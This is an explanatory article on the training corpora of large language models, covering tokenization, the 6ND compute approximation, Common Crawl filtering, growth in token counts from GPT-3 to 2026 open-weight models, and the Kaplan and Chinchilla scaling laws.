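# Training corpora from GPT-3 to Llama 3: token counts, deduplication and filtering

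## What a training corpus is and how its size is counted

A training corpus is the text from which a language model learns. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next piece. Today's chatbots and coding assistants are language models that have had further training. Developers get most of the text from the web, and the quantity has grown quickly. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion units of text in 2020, and Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion in 2024.

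People cite training corpus sizes in arguments about how fast AI is improving and whether the world's supply of text will last. These figures are easy to misread because "dataset size" can mean three different quantities, and the unit of measurement varies between model families.

### Tokens, parameters and loss

Developers measure the size of a training corpus in tokens. Before training, they run the text through a tokenizer, a program that cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each one with a number. Most vocabularies are built with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, finds the pair of neighboring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new piece, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words become single tokens, while rare words and unusual names split into several.

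On average, a token is somewhat shorter than an English word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used WebText2, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit. Its 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,318 billion words and 3,059 billion tokens for a much larger open corpus, or about 1.3 tokens per word.

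A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that determine its output, and training adjusts them. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model processes a passage and, at each position, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the probability of the token that actually comes next, then adjusts all the parameters to raise that probability. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so ordinary web pages can serve as training material.

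The measure of success is the loss, the average error over all the tokens predicted:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token *t* | the tokens before it)

Here T is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2 means the model gave the correct token a typical probability (a geometric mean) of e⁻², or about 13.5 percent.

### How tokens translate into compute

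Researchers count the cost of training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues gave an approximation that the field has used ever since:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. When the model computes its predictions (the forward pass), each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Working out how the loss would respond to a change in each parameter (the backward pass) takes about twice as many operations, which adds 4 more.

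In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) calculated GPT-3's training compute as 6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. For the largest Llama 3 model, the same formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure Meta's Llama team reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The match is a weak test of the formula, since the team may well have used it to get that figure.

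The formula 6ND leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the earlier ones in a passage. This part grows with the length of the passage and not just with the number of parameters. Brown and colleagues put attention at less than 10 percent of the total for most models of their time. Kaplan and colleagues also give a longer expression that includes the missing part. With the dimensions of the largest Llama 3 model (126 layers, a width of 16,384, passages of about 8,000 tokens), it adds roughly 4 percent. A more detailed count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) is higher, at 1.12 to 1.20 times 6ND for three models of the Llama 2 family. Errors of this size matter for planning a budget but hardly affect a comparison of GPT-3 with Llama 3, whose training compute differs by a factor of about 120.

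More importantly, N has to be the number of parameters that are active for each token. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so their total parameter count would overstate the compute used. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses the approximation, with N defined this way.

D counts every token that the model processes, including repeats, so a second pass over the same text takes as much compute as the first. Doubling N raises the formula's compute estimate as much as doubling D, but the formula can't be used to predict which would lower the loss more.

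### Common Crawl and the way from web page to corpus

The main source of web text is Common Crawl, a US nonprofit. Its crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, follows robots.txt files, which site owners can use to block crawlers. Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month, free of charge. Its archive goes back to 2008 and now exceeds 10 pebibytes, or about 11 million gigabytes. According to a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study that Common Crawl cites, at least 64 percent of 47 large language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on text that included filtered Common Crawl data.

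The size of a crawl is a poor guide to how much text it contains. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages and 360 tebibytes of uncompressed content. Most of this content is page code and other material that a language model has no use for. When compressed, the raw pages take up 84.78 tebibytes, while the plain text from those pages takes up only 5.84. Only 0.7 billion of the web addresses had never appeared in an earlier crawl. Common Crawl also notes in its statistics that a single crawl contains duplicates, so it has fewer distinct addresses and distinct contents than pages. Adding up the monthly totals would therefore greatly overestimate how much text the archive holds.

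Developers turn a web crawl into a training corpus in five stages: text extraction, deduplication, filtering by hand-written rules, filtering by classifiers (small models that score documents), and mixing, where they decide how much of each source to use. The order varies somewhat, and some developers skip the classifiers.

Most of the raw text collected for a training corpus is discarded. Soldaini and colleagues started with about 200 terabytes of raw text and ended with 11 terabytes. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues cut 45 terabytes of Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1 percent of the original size.

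### Pool, corpus and tokens seen

The pool is the raw text developers collect, before any filtering. The corpus is what remains after extraction, deduplication and filtering. Tokens seen, the D of the formula, is the number of tokens the model processes during training, with repeats counted each time. An epoch is one full pass over a corpus or over one source within it.

GPT-3 shows how far apart these can be. Its pool was mostly the 45 terabytes of Common Crawl text, from crawls of 2016 to 2019. The filtered remainder came to 410 billion tokens, and together with four smaller sources it formed a corpus of 499 billion. The model saw 300 billion tokens. OpenAI did not simply stop three fifths of the way through, however. Brown and colleagues set the share of each source by their view of its quality instead of its size:

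| Source | Tokens in the corpus | Share of the training mix | Share × 300 billion tokens | Epochs, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% | 180 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 22% | 66 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% | 24 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% | 24 billion | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia (English) | 3 billion | 3% | 9 billion | 3.4 |

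The fourth column is calculated by multiplication, and the rest comes from Brown and colleagues. Their shares add up to 101 percent, which rounding explains. Rounding cannot explain why they report 2.9 epochs for the source of 19 billion tokens, since drawing 66 billion tokens from it would be 3.5 epochs.

GPT-3's training went through Wikipedia more than three times but covered no more than half of the filtered web text, so a given Wikipedia article had nearly eight times the weight of a given web page. Brown and colleagues accepted "a small amount of overfitting", or fitting the repeated texts too closely, in exchange for better material. If the software went through each source once before repeating any of it, GPT-3 was trained on around 240 billion different tokens, less than half of its corpus, and about 60 billion repeats.

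People often confuse the size of a corpus with the number of tokens seen in training. *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a technical overview, says GPT-3 was "trained with 499 Billion tokens", but that is the size of the corpus. Using that number in 6ND overstates the training compute by two thirds. Common Crawl says on its website that its data supplied more than 80 percent of GPT-3's training tokens. That is correct for the corpus (410 of 499 billion tokens), but Common Crawl data made up 60 percent of the tokens seen in training.

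Researchers use the word "pool" loosely. DCLM-Pool, which *DataComp-LM* (2024) introduced, is a pool in the strict sense. It contains the extracted text of every Common Crawl release from 2013 to 2022 and takes up 340 terabytes compressed. But *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) applies the term "data pool" to 24 trillion tokens that had already been lightly filtered. In *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of open models, a "pool" is a selected collection of about 2 trillion tokens, from which the developers drew 100 billion for a short stage after the main pretraining. Before comparing token counts, a reader has to find out which stage of the process each one belongs to.

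### Why a token is not a fixed amount of text

Even two counts of the same kind may not be directly comparable, because each model family has its own tokenizer. Meta changed its tokenizer between Llama 2 and Llama 3, to one with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that this raised the average token length on a sample of English text from 3.17 characters to 3.94. The same English text therefore makes about 20 percent fewer tokens, and since compute depends on the number of tokens, the model can process more text with the same amount of compute. Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens would be roughly 19 trillion in Llama 2's tokens. This conversion is rough because the ratio was measured on English text, while 17 percent of the training mix was code and 8 percent was text in other languages.

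The amount of text a token covers also depends on the kind of text. Based on the totals Soldaini and colleagues give for their corpus, a token covers about 4.0 bytes of web text but only 2.5 bytes of computer code (in plain English text, a byte is one character). Language matters for a similar reason, since byte-pair encoding creates long tokens only for strings that are frequent in the sample used to build the tokenizer. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), which infers the makeup of that sample from the tokenizer itself, estimates that the sample for GPT-2's tokenizer was 99.1 percent English. OpenAI reused that tokenizer for GPT-3. Its later tokenizer for GPT-4o, built from a far more multilingual sample, needs fewer tokens for the same text in other languages.

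Loss figures also depend on the tokenizer, because loss is an average per token. A model with a loss of 2.0 and tokens averaging 3.17 characters has a loss of 0.63 per character. A model that predicts the same text equally well with tokens averaging 3.94 characters would have a loss of 2.5 per token. It would look worse only because each prediction covers more text. For the same reason, Kaplan and colleagues warn that some constants in their equations depend on the tokenizer and have no fundamental meaning.

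When developers publish no token count, outsiders sometimes estimate one from the size of the files, and the result can be badly wrong. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) estimated the token count of WebText, GPT-2's 40-gigabyte corpus, from the ratio in GPT-3's filtered Common Crawl data, which held 400 billion tokens in 570 gigabytes. The result was 28 billion tokens, or 1.4 bytes per token, which is implausibly low for English. WebText2, an enlarged version of the same corpus, held 22.9 billion tokens in 96 gigabytes with the same tokenizer, or 4.2 bytes per token. At that ratio, WebText would have held between 9 and 10 billion tokens. The error probably arose because the 570 gigabytes were compressed, as Brown and colleagues say the 45 terabytes were before filtering. *Inverse Scaling* then used the 28 billion as D, the number of training tokens, in the compute formula, which would require GPT-2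 to have made exactly one pass over its corpus.

An error of this kind can reach a factor of three. The choice of tokenizer alone usually has a smaller effect on the token count, at least for English. The counts from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 tokenizers differ by around a quarter, whereas Llama 3 processed fifty times as many tokens in training as GPT-3.

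## How token counts grew from GPT-3 to Llama 3 and after

The number of tokens used to train leading language models rose 52-fold between GPT-3 in May 2020 and the largest Llama 3 model in July 2024. Almost all of the increase came after the start of 2022. Published counts kept rising until April 2025, when the highest were between 36 and 40 trillion. A year later, the largest new counts were slightly lower. The figures vary in quality because some developers publish their counts, while outsiders have to estimate the others.

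In the table below, B stands for billion and T for trillion. Where a cell has two numbers, they are the total and active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Tokens seen | Tokens per parameter | Basis of the token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175B | 0.30T | 1.7 | developer |
| Gopher | Dec 2021 | 280B | 0.30T | 1.1 | database |
| Chinchilla | Mar 2022 | 70B | 1.4T | 20 | database |
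| PaLM | Apr 2022 | 540B | 0.77T | 1.4 | from compute |
| LLaMA | Feb 2023 | 65B | 1.4T | 22 | from compute |
| Llama 2 | Jul 2023 | 70B | 2.0T | 29 | database |
| Llama 3 | Apr 2024 | 70B | about 15T | 210 | developer |
| Llama 3.1 | Jul 2024 | 405B | 15.6T | 39 | developer |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 671B / 37B | 15T | 22 / 400 | database |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Apr 2025 | 400B / 17B | 22T | 55 / 1,300 | from compute |
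| Llama 4 Scout | Apr 2025 | 109B / 17B | 40T | 370 / 2,400 | from compute |
| Qwen3 | Apr 2025 | 235B / 22B | 36T | 150 / 1,600 | developer |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | 1T / 32B | 15.5T | 16 / 480 | developer |
| GLM-4.5 | Aug 2025 | 355B / 32B | 23T | 65 / 720 | database |
| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | 744B / 40B | 28.5T | 38 / 710 | unconfirmed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Apr 2026 | 284B / 13B | 32T | 110 / 2,500 | developer |
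| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 1.6T / 49B | 33T | 21 / 670 | developer |

Rows marked "developer" use figures from the reports of the companies that trained the models. For the Chinese models, these reports are *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) from Alibaba, *Kimi K2* (2025) from Moonshot AI and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) from DeepSeek. Rows marked "database" use a table by Epoch AI, a research institute that records the data and compute behind notable AI models. Where the table's dataset figure looks doubtful or measures something else, the token count here is calculated from its compute figure. The parameter counts of GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, come from *GLM-5* (2026), but the model's token count is unconfirmed.

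GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher, released nineteen months apart, were trained on the same number of tokens. The 52-fold increase from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 came in three steps: a factor of 4.7 from Gopher to Chinchilla, 1.4 from Chinchilla to Llama 2, and 7.8 from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1. The last step was less abrupt across the industry than within Meta. Alibaba had trained Qwen-72B on 3 trillion tokens by November 2023, and the compute that Epoch AI lists for Databricks' DBRX, released a month before Llama 3, implies about 12 trillion.

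Tokens per parameter also rose, from 1.7 for GPT-3 to 39 for the largest Llama 3.1 model, but the ratio varies widely between models. Meta trained Llama 3 models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on about the same amount of text, so the smallest had nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) gives 4 trillion training tokens for Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and 12 trillion for the 12-billion one, or about 1,000 per parameter for each. For mixture-of-experts models, the ratio also depends on whether one counts total or active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 21 tokens per total parameter, almost the same as Chinchilla, and 670 per active parameter.

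### Problems in the main public table

Epoch AI's table, which people often use to calculate growth rates, covers language models from 2010 to August 2025. It gives dataset sizes and, for most models, compute figures. The sizes are in "datapoints", which seem to be words for some models and tokens for others.

The compute column offers a way to check, because C ≈ 6ND can be rearranged to D ≈ C/6N:

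| Entry | Listed size | Tokens implied by compute | Listed ÷ implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (540B) | 0.58T | 0.77T | 0.75 |
| Llama 2-7B | 1.5T | 2.0T | 0.75 |
| Falcon-180B | 2.6T | 3.5T | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 6.8T | 8.8T | 0.77 |
| Chinchilla (70B) | 1.4T | 1.4T | 1.0 |
| Llama 2-70B | 2.0T | 1.9T | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 16T | 15.6T | 1.0 |

A token corresponds to about three quarters of an English word, which is the ratio in the first four rows. The ratio is clearest in the two Llama 2 entries, which are listed at 1.5 and 2.0 trillion even though Meta released both models on the same day and the compute figures imply about 2 trillion tokens for each. GPT-3's entry of 370 billion is probably the number of words in its whole corpus, including text that GPT-3 was not trained on, since three quarters of the corpus's 499 billion tokens is 374 billion.

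The check can be wrong for a single model. It gives 375 billion tokens for Gopher, which DeepMind trained on 300 billion, presumably because the compute figure includes operations that 6ND leaves out. The ratio for LLaMA-65B is 0.92, which fits neither unit, though a little repetition of some sources would explain it. But four ratios so close to 0.75 are unlikely to be a coincidence.

Some entries give the size of the corpus, while others give the number of tokens seen in training. All three Llama 4 models are listed at 30 trillion tokens, but estimates from training compute and active parameters are 30 trillion for Behemoth, the largest, 22 trillion for Maverick and 40 trillion for Scout. The listed figure is apparently the size of a shared corpus. Maverick was trained on only part of it, and Scout was trained on some of it more than once. Llama 4 was also trained on images, so text is only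 part of that corpus.

The oddest entry in Epoch AI's table is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The table lists 150 trillion training tokens for it, four times as many as for Qwen3, and 23 trillion for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, released the same day. OpenAI gave no exact count for either. The models have 5.1 and 3.6 billion active parameters respectively, and multiplying 6 by the active parameters and the token count gives each model's listed compute to within about 10 percent, so someone most likely calculated the token counts from the compute. That calculation assumes that all the compute went into pretraining. Reasoning models such as these also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. If that took up much of the compute budget, the true pretraining count is far lower than 150 trillion.

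A developer's own figures can disagree. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama 2, whereas the usual figure is 2 trillion. The same paper says the largest Llama 3 model used "almost 50×" the compute of the largest Llama 2 model. Using 6ND, the ratio is 50 with 1.8 trillion tokens and 45 with 2 trillion, so the compute comparison doesn't settle which token count is correct.

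The effect of these errors depends on the length of the period. Confusing words with tokens changes a figure by a third, which would shift an annual growth rate by at most 2 percent over fifteen years but could hide a real change or create a false one over one or two. A single bad entry at the end of a series distorts the rate more. By Epoch AI's own dataset sizes, the largest datasets grew 2.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to Qwen3, or 3.2-fold a year if the endpoint is gpt-oss-120b instead.

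### Growth per year, and why estimates differ

If a count goes from D₁ to D₂ in *m* months, the annual growth factor is:

g = (D₂/D₁)^(12/*m*)

Training token counts rose from 300 billion for GPT-3 to 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1, a 52-fold increase in 50 months. That is growth by a factor of 2.6 a year, or a doubling about every nine months. The rate depends heavily on the endpoints because growth was so uneven. From Gopher to Llama 3.1 the yearly factor is about 4.5, and from GPT-3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro it is 2.2.

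Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, compared with the 2.6-fold annual growth in training tokens from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1. At Epoch AI's rate, Llama 3.1 would have been trained on about 70 trillion tokens.

The choice of models is a more likely explanation for this gap than the mixture of words and tokens. Epoch AI's own entries for GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 differ by a factor of 43, or 2.5 times a year, which is slightly less than 2.6, so the mixture doesn't explain the gap. In the 2010s, many notable language models came from academic groups who trained them on small standard collections, and several entries have only about 930,000 datapoints. One of them dates from May 2020, the same month as GPT-3, whose dataset was 400,000 times larger. Such models almost disappear from the table from 2022 on. If the 3.7 is the slope of a line fitted through all the entries, as seems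 likely, part of it reflects the disappearance of models trained on small datasets and not growth in the largest datasets.

The largest datasets grew much more slowly over the long run. In 2013, Google trained a version of Word2Vec, an early system that represents words as lists of numbers, on 33 billion words. Eleven and a half years later, Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens. That is about 1,100 times as much, or average growth of 1.8 times a year.

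When training repeats text, a model also processes more tokens than its dataset contains. Google's BERT-Large, a 2018 language model with 340 million parameters, had a dataset of 3.3 billion words. Its listed compute implies that it processed about 140 billion tokens, so training must have gone over the text some 40 times, or slightly fewer allowing for the difference between words and tokens. GPT-3's dataset was more than 100 times as large as BERT's, but GPT-3 processed only about twice as many tokens. Much of the growth in datasets around 2019 therefore replaced repeated text with new text, which developers could do only once, and added little to the amount of training.

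Annual growth of 2.6 times describes leading models since 2020 better than Epoch AI's figure of 3.7, which describes the typical notable model over fifteen years. Extrapolating from today's largest training runs at Epoch AI's rate will overestimate future token counts.

### Who still publishes token counts

Most developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, still state how much text they used. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases from 17 open-weight model families against 24 criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a rating of what AI developers disclose. Thirty-seven releases met the criterion for data size, but only three met the criterion for the share of each subject domain, two for the share of each language, and none for overlap between the training data and the tests used to evaluate the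 model.

Later releases often disclose less than earlier ones. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 out of 24 to 3 over its six releases, while Llama's fell from 10 to 6 and then rose to 8. Meta's report on the first LLaMA named its sources and gave the share of each, but its later reports give only broader descriptions or shares by category. The scoring is somewhat strict, since documentation that addresses a criterion but falls short of it can still score zero. A language model also did the first round of coding, though both authors then checked every entry. Still, the pattern explains why it is possible to compile a table of token counts but not one of distinct tokens or of text written by other models. For example, readers know that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, but they know very little about which ones.

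There is no token count for most of the leading closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service or its partners. Epoch AI's table has no entry for any Claude or Gemini model, and its last entries for closed flagship models from OpenAI and Google are GPT-4 and PaLM 2, both from 2023. Neither company published a token count for these models. The table lists 4.9 trillion datapoints and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, and 2.7 trillion datapoints for PaLM 2. These are outside estimates, but the table doesn't distinguish them from developers' figures. Any token count for a later closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic should also be treated as an outside estimate unless the company itself is the source.

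Some companies publish token counts for some of their models but not others. Google gives them for its open Gemma models but not for Gemini. Moonshot AI, an open-weight developer, gave an exact count for Kimi K2 in 2025. The model card (the short description that accompanies a release) for *Kimi K3*, the much larger successor released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters but no token count.

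Kimi K3 also shows how far off outside estimates can be. Before Moonshot AI released the model's parameters, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, estimated that 50 billion parameters were active, less than half the true number. Dividing the true training compute by six times that estimate would have given more than twice the actual token count.

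### Whether growth has slowed since 2025

In April 2024 the highest published count was Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens. A year later it was Qwen3's 36 trillion, 2.4 times as much and close to the earlier trend. At a growth rate of 2.6 times a year, a leading model in April 2026 would have been trained on about 94 trillion tokens, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion.

Comparing models within one family gives better evidence of a trend than comparing models from two companies, particularly since each company has its own tokenizer. DeepSeek kept its V3 tokenizer for V4 apart from a few added special tokens, so the two counts are almost directly comparable. They rose from 15 to 33 trillion in sixteen months, or 1.8 times a year. *ChatGLM* (2024) reports that Zhipu AI's corpus had around 10 trillion tokens in June 2024. It grew to 23 trillion for GLM-4.5 fourteen months later, about twofold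 a year. If the 28.5 trillion for GLM-5 is right, the annual rate has since dropped to about 1.5. Earlier increases were much steeper. Alibaba's count rose from 3 trillion tokens to 36 trillion in seventeen months, nearly sixfold a year, and Meta's rose almost eightfold in the year between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1.

Tokenizers are one thing that could make growth look slower than it is. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens for a model whose tokenizer can merge several words into a single token. The same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers in the report's comparison. If other developers adopt such tokenizers, their counts will fall by about a fifth for the same text.

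A reported token count can also leave out earlier training, because developers don't always start from scratch. Moonshot AI built Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 further on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, as *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes. Kimi K2 had already been trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which brings the total to about 30 trillion. That is about twice Kimi K2's count seven months earlier, but still below Qwen3's.

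The biggest gap in the evidence concerns closed models, which include the strongest systems of 2026. Their developers could have trained on far more than 40 trillion tokens without outsiders knowing. The published figures are therefore evidence of a slowdown among open-weight developers, but they provide little information about the companies with the most compute.

Among the open-weight developers, token counts stopped growing while compute continued to rise. By the 6ND estimate, training the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴, twice as much, on slightly fewer tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed more compute because it has 49 billion active parameters, compared with Qwen3's 22 billion. Llama 3.1 used four times the compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on less than half as many tokens.

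## Why developers trained on more tokens

Token counts stayed near 300 billion until early 2022 because the best available research supported spending additional compute on larger models. That March, DeepMind showed that a smaller model trained on more text reaches a lower loss for the same compute. Developers later trained small models on far more text than DeepMind had found optimal, because small models are cheaper to run.

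### The 2020 advice to build larger models

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts the loss of a larger one. Kaplan and colleagues used theirs to work out how a developer should divide a compute budget between parameters (N) and tokens (D):

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. The reasoning was that larger models learn more from each token, so the best use of compute is to train a very large model and stop long before the loss levels off. The paper states that "big models may be more important than big data."

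GPT-3 used more text than this law recommended. For GPT-3's compute, the constants in the paper's appendix give roughly 310 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens, assuming OpenAI trained at the batch size the paper suggests. But later developers kept the token count about the same and enlarged the model. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens.

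These scaling laws warranted caution from the start, partly because the largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, less than 1 percent of GPT-3's size. Kaplan and colleagues also pointed out that their equations contradict each other at large scale, because the recommended amount of text would be too small to reach the loss that the compute law predicts. They estimated that this happens at around 9 × 10²³ FLOP, about three times GPT-3's compute, but thought the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

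### The Chinchilla experiments

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) re-examined how to split a fixed compute budget between model size and training tokens. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways.

One method used training curves, which record the loss as training goes on. The team trained each model size for four lengths. Then, for each of 1,500 amounts of compute, they looked up which model had the lowest loss.

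In another method, the team set nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each, giving smaller models more tokens so that every run used the full budget. For each budget, plotting final loss against model size gives a U-shaped curve, because the smallest models have too few parameters and the largest are trained on too little text. The lowest point on the curve is the best model size for that budget.

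The remaining method was to fit a formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because no model can predict text perfectly. The term A/N^α is the loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β the loss that comes from limited training text. To find the best split, one replaces D with C/6N and looks for the N with the lowest loss. At that point:

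αA/N^α = βB/D^β

This means that 1 percent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1 percent more tokens, so N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow with the square root of compute, and the number of tokens per parameter stays constant.

| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed compute budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
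| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from these results. Hoffmann and colleagues used the training curves to calculate that a model with 1 billion parameters would need 20.2 billion tokens and one with 1 trillion would need 21.2 trillion. A model of GPT-3's size would need 3.7 trillion, twelve times what OpenAI used.

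DeepMind tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as training Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6 percent right and Gopher 60.0 percent. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, a collection of 62 varied tasks, it averaged 65.1 percent against Gopher's 54.4 percent.

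Other differences could also have affected the comparison. The team changed the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), the tokenizer and the mix of sources, and a larger training set is more likely to contain some test material. But these differences are small next to a fourfold cut in model size and a more than fourfold increase in tokens, and the result matched a prediction the team had made from much smaller models.

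### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference from Kaplan and colleagues' results to the learning rate, which sets how much the parameters change at each step. Developers usually lower it gradually over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model, so the losses they recorded partway through were higher than those of a run planned to end at that point.

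This turned out to be a minor factor. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 law and then corrected its setup one step at a time. The table shows their results on RefinedWeb, a filtered web corpus:

| Setup | Exponent for parameters | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 setup | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
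| Last layer's compute included | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning rate lowered to fit each run's length | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each model size, learning rate not lowered | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The 2020 count left out the compute of the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The omitted share is about 10 percent for the larger models in the experiments but about 90 percent for the smallest. The warmup, an opening phase in which the learning rate rises from a low value, lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model, so small models had to process more text than was ideal to complete it. They also trained on such large batches that their parameters changed only a few hundred times.

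All of these choices distorted the results for small models, and the error grew when researchers extrapolated to large ones. Lowering the learning rate to fit each run reduces the loss but has little effect on the best split of compute between model size and training tokens. It moved the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571, and the final setup reached 0.497 without lowering the learning rate at all.

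Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the gap to Kaplan and colleagues leaving embedding parameters out of their counts. These parameters are the numbers that represent each vocabulary entry, and they make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate losses for models of the sizes in the 2020 study, counted parameters as that study did, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

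They had a smaller discrepancy to explain than Porian and colleagues, which is probably why one cause was nearly enough. They started from an exponent of 0.73, which includes a correction for batch size that Kaplan and colleagues made afterward, while Porian and colleagues started from the uncorrected 0.88. Both papers support Chinchilla's near-equal scaling, but their experiments were small. The largest compute budget in the stepwise reproduction was about 12,000 times smaller than GPT-3's.

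### An error in the published Chinchilla formula

The constants that DeepMind published for the loss formula don't fit its own data well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from a chart in the paper. The position of each dot gave the model size and compute, and its color gave the loss to within about 0.01. They then fitted the formula again:

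| | E | A | α | B | β | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | about 70 |
| Refitted | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | about 20 |

The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the other two methods and the Chinchilla model itself. The refit removes the contradiction. One of the paper's lead authors later confirmed that DeepMind's fitting software had stopped before finding the best values because the team averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. The paper also introduced error by rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone raises the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

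The refit still supported the rule of 20, but anyone who used the published constants repeated the error. The refitted values are also uncertain. The standard error of B is 1,293, more than half its value, although errors in B and β partly cancel. The exponent for parameters is more certain, at 0.51 with a standard error of 0.02.

A different form of the formula may also work better. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with the way the 2020 law linked parameters and tokens. On one large collection of training runs, this roughly halved the prediction error within the range of the data. But the two formulas did about equally well at the farthest extrapolation, and developers planning a large run need accurate extrapolation most.

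### What GPT-3's compute could have bought

At 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so C = 6ND becomes 120N², and the best model size is √(C/120). The table applies this to three models without mixture-of-experts layers. Its losses are calculated from the refitted constants and can be compared with one another, but not with losses that OpenAI or Meta measured, because those involve different text and tokenizers.

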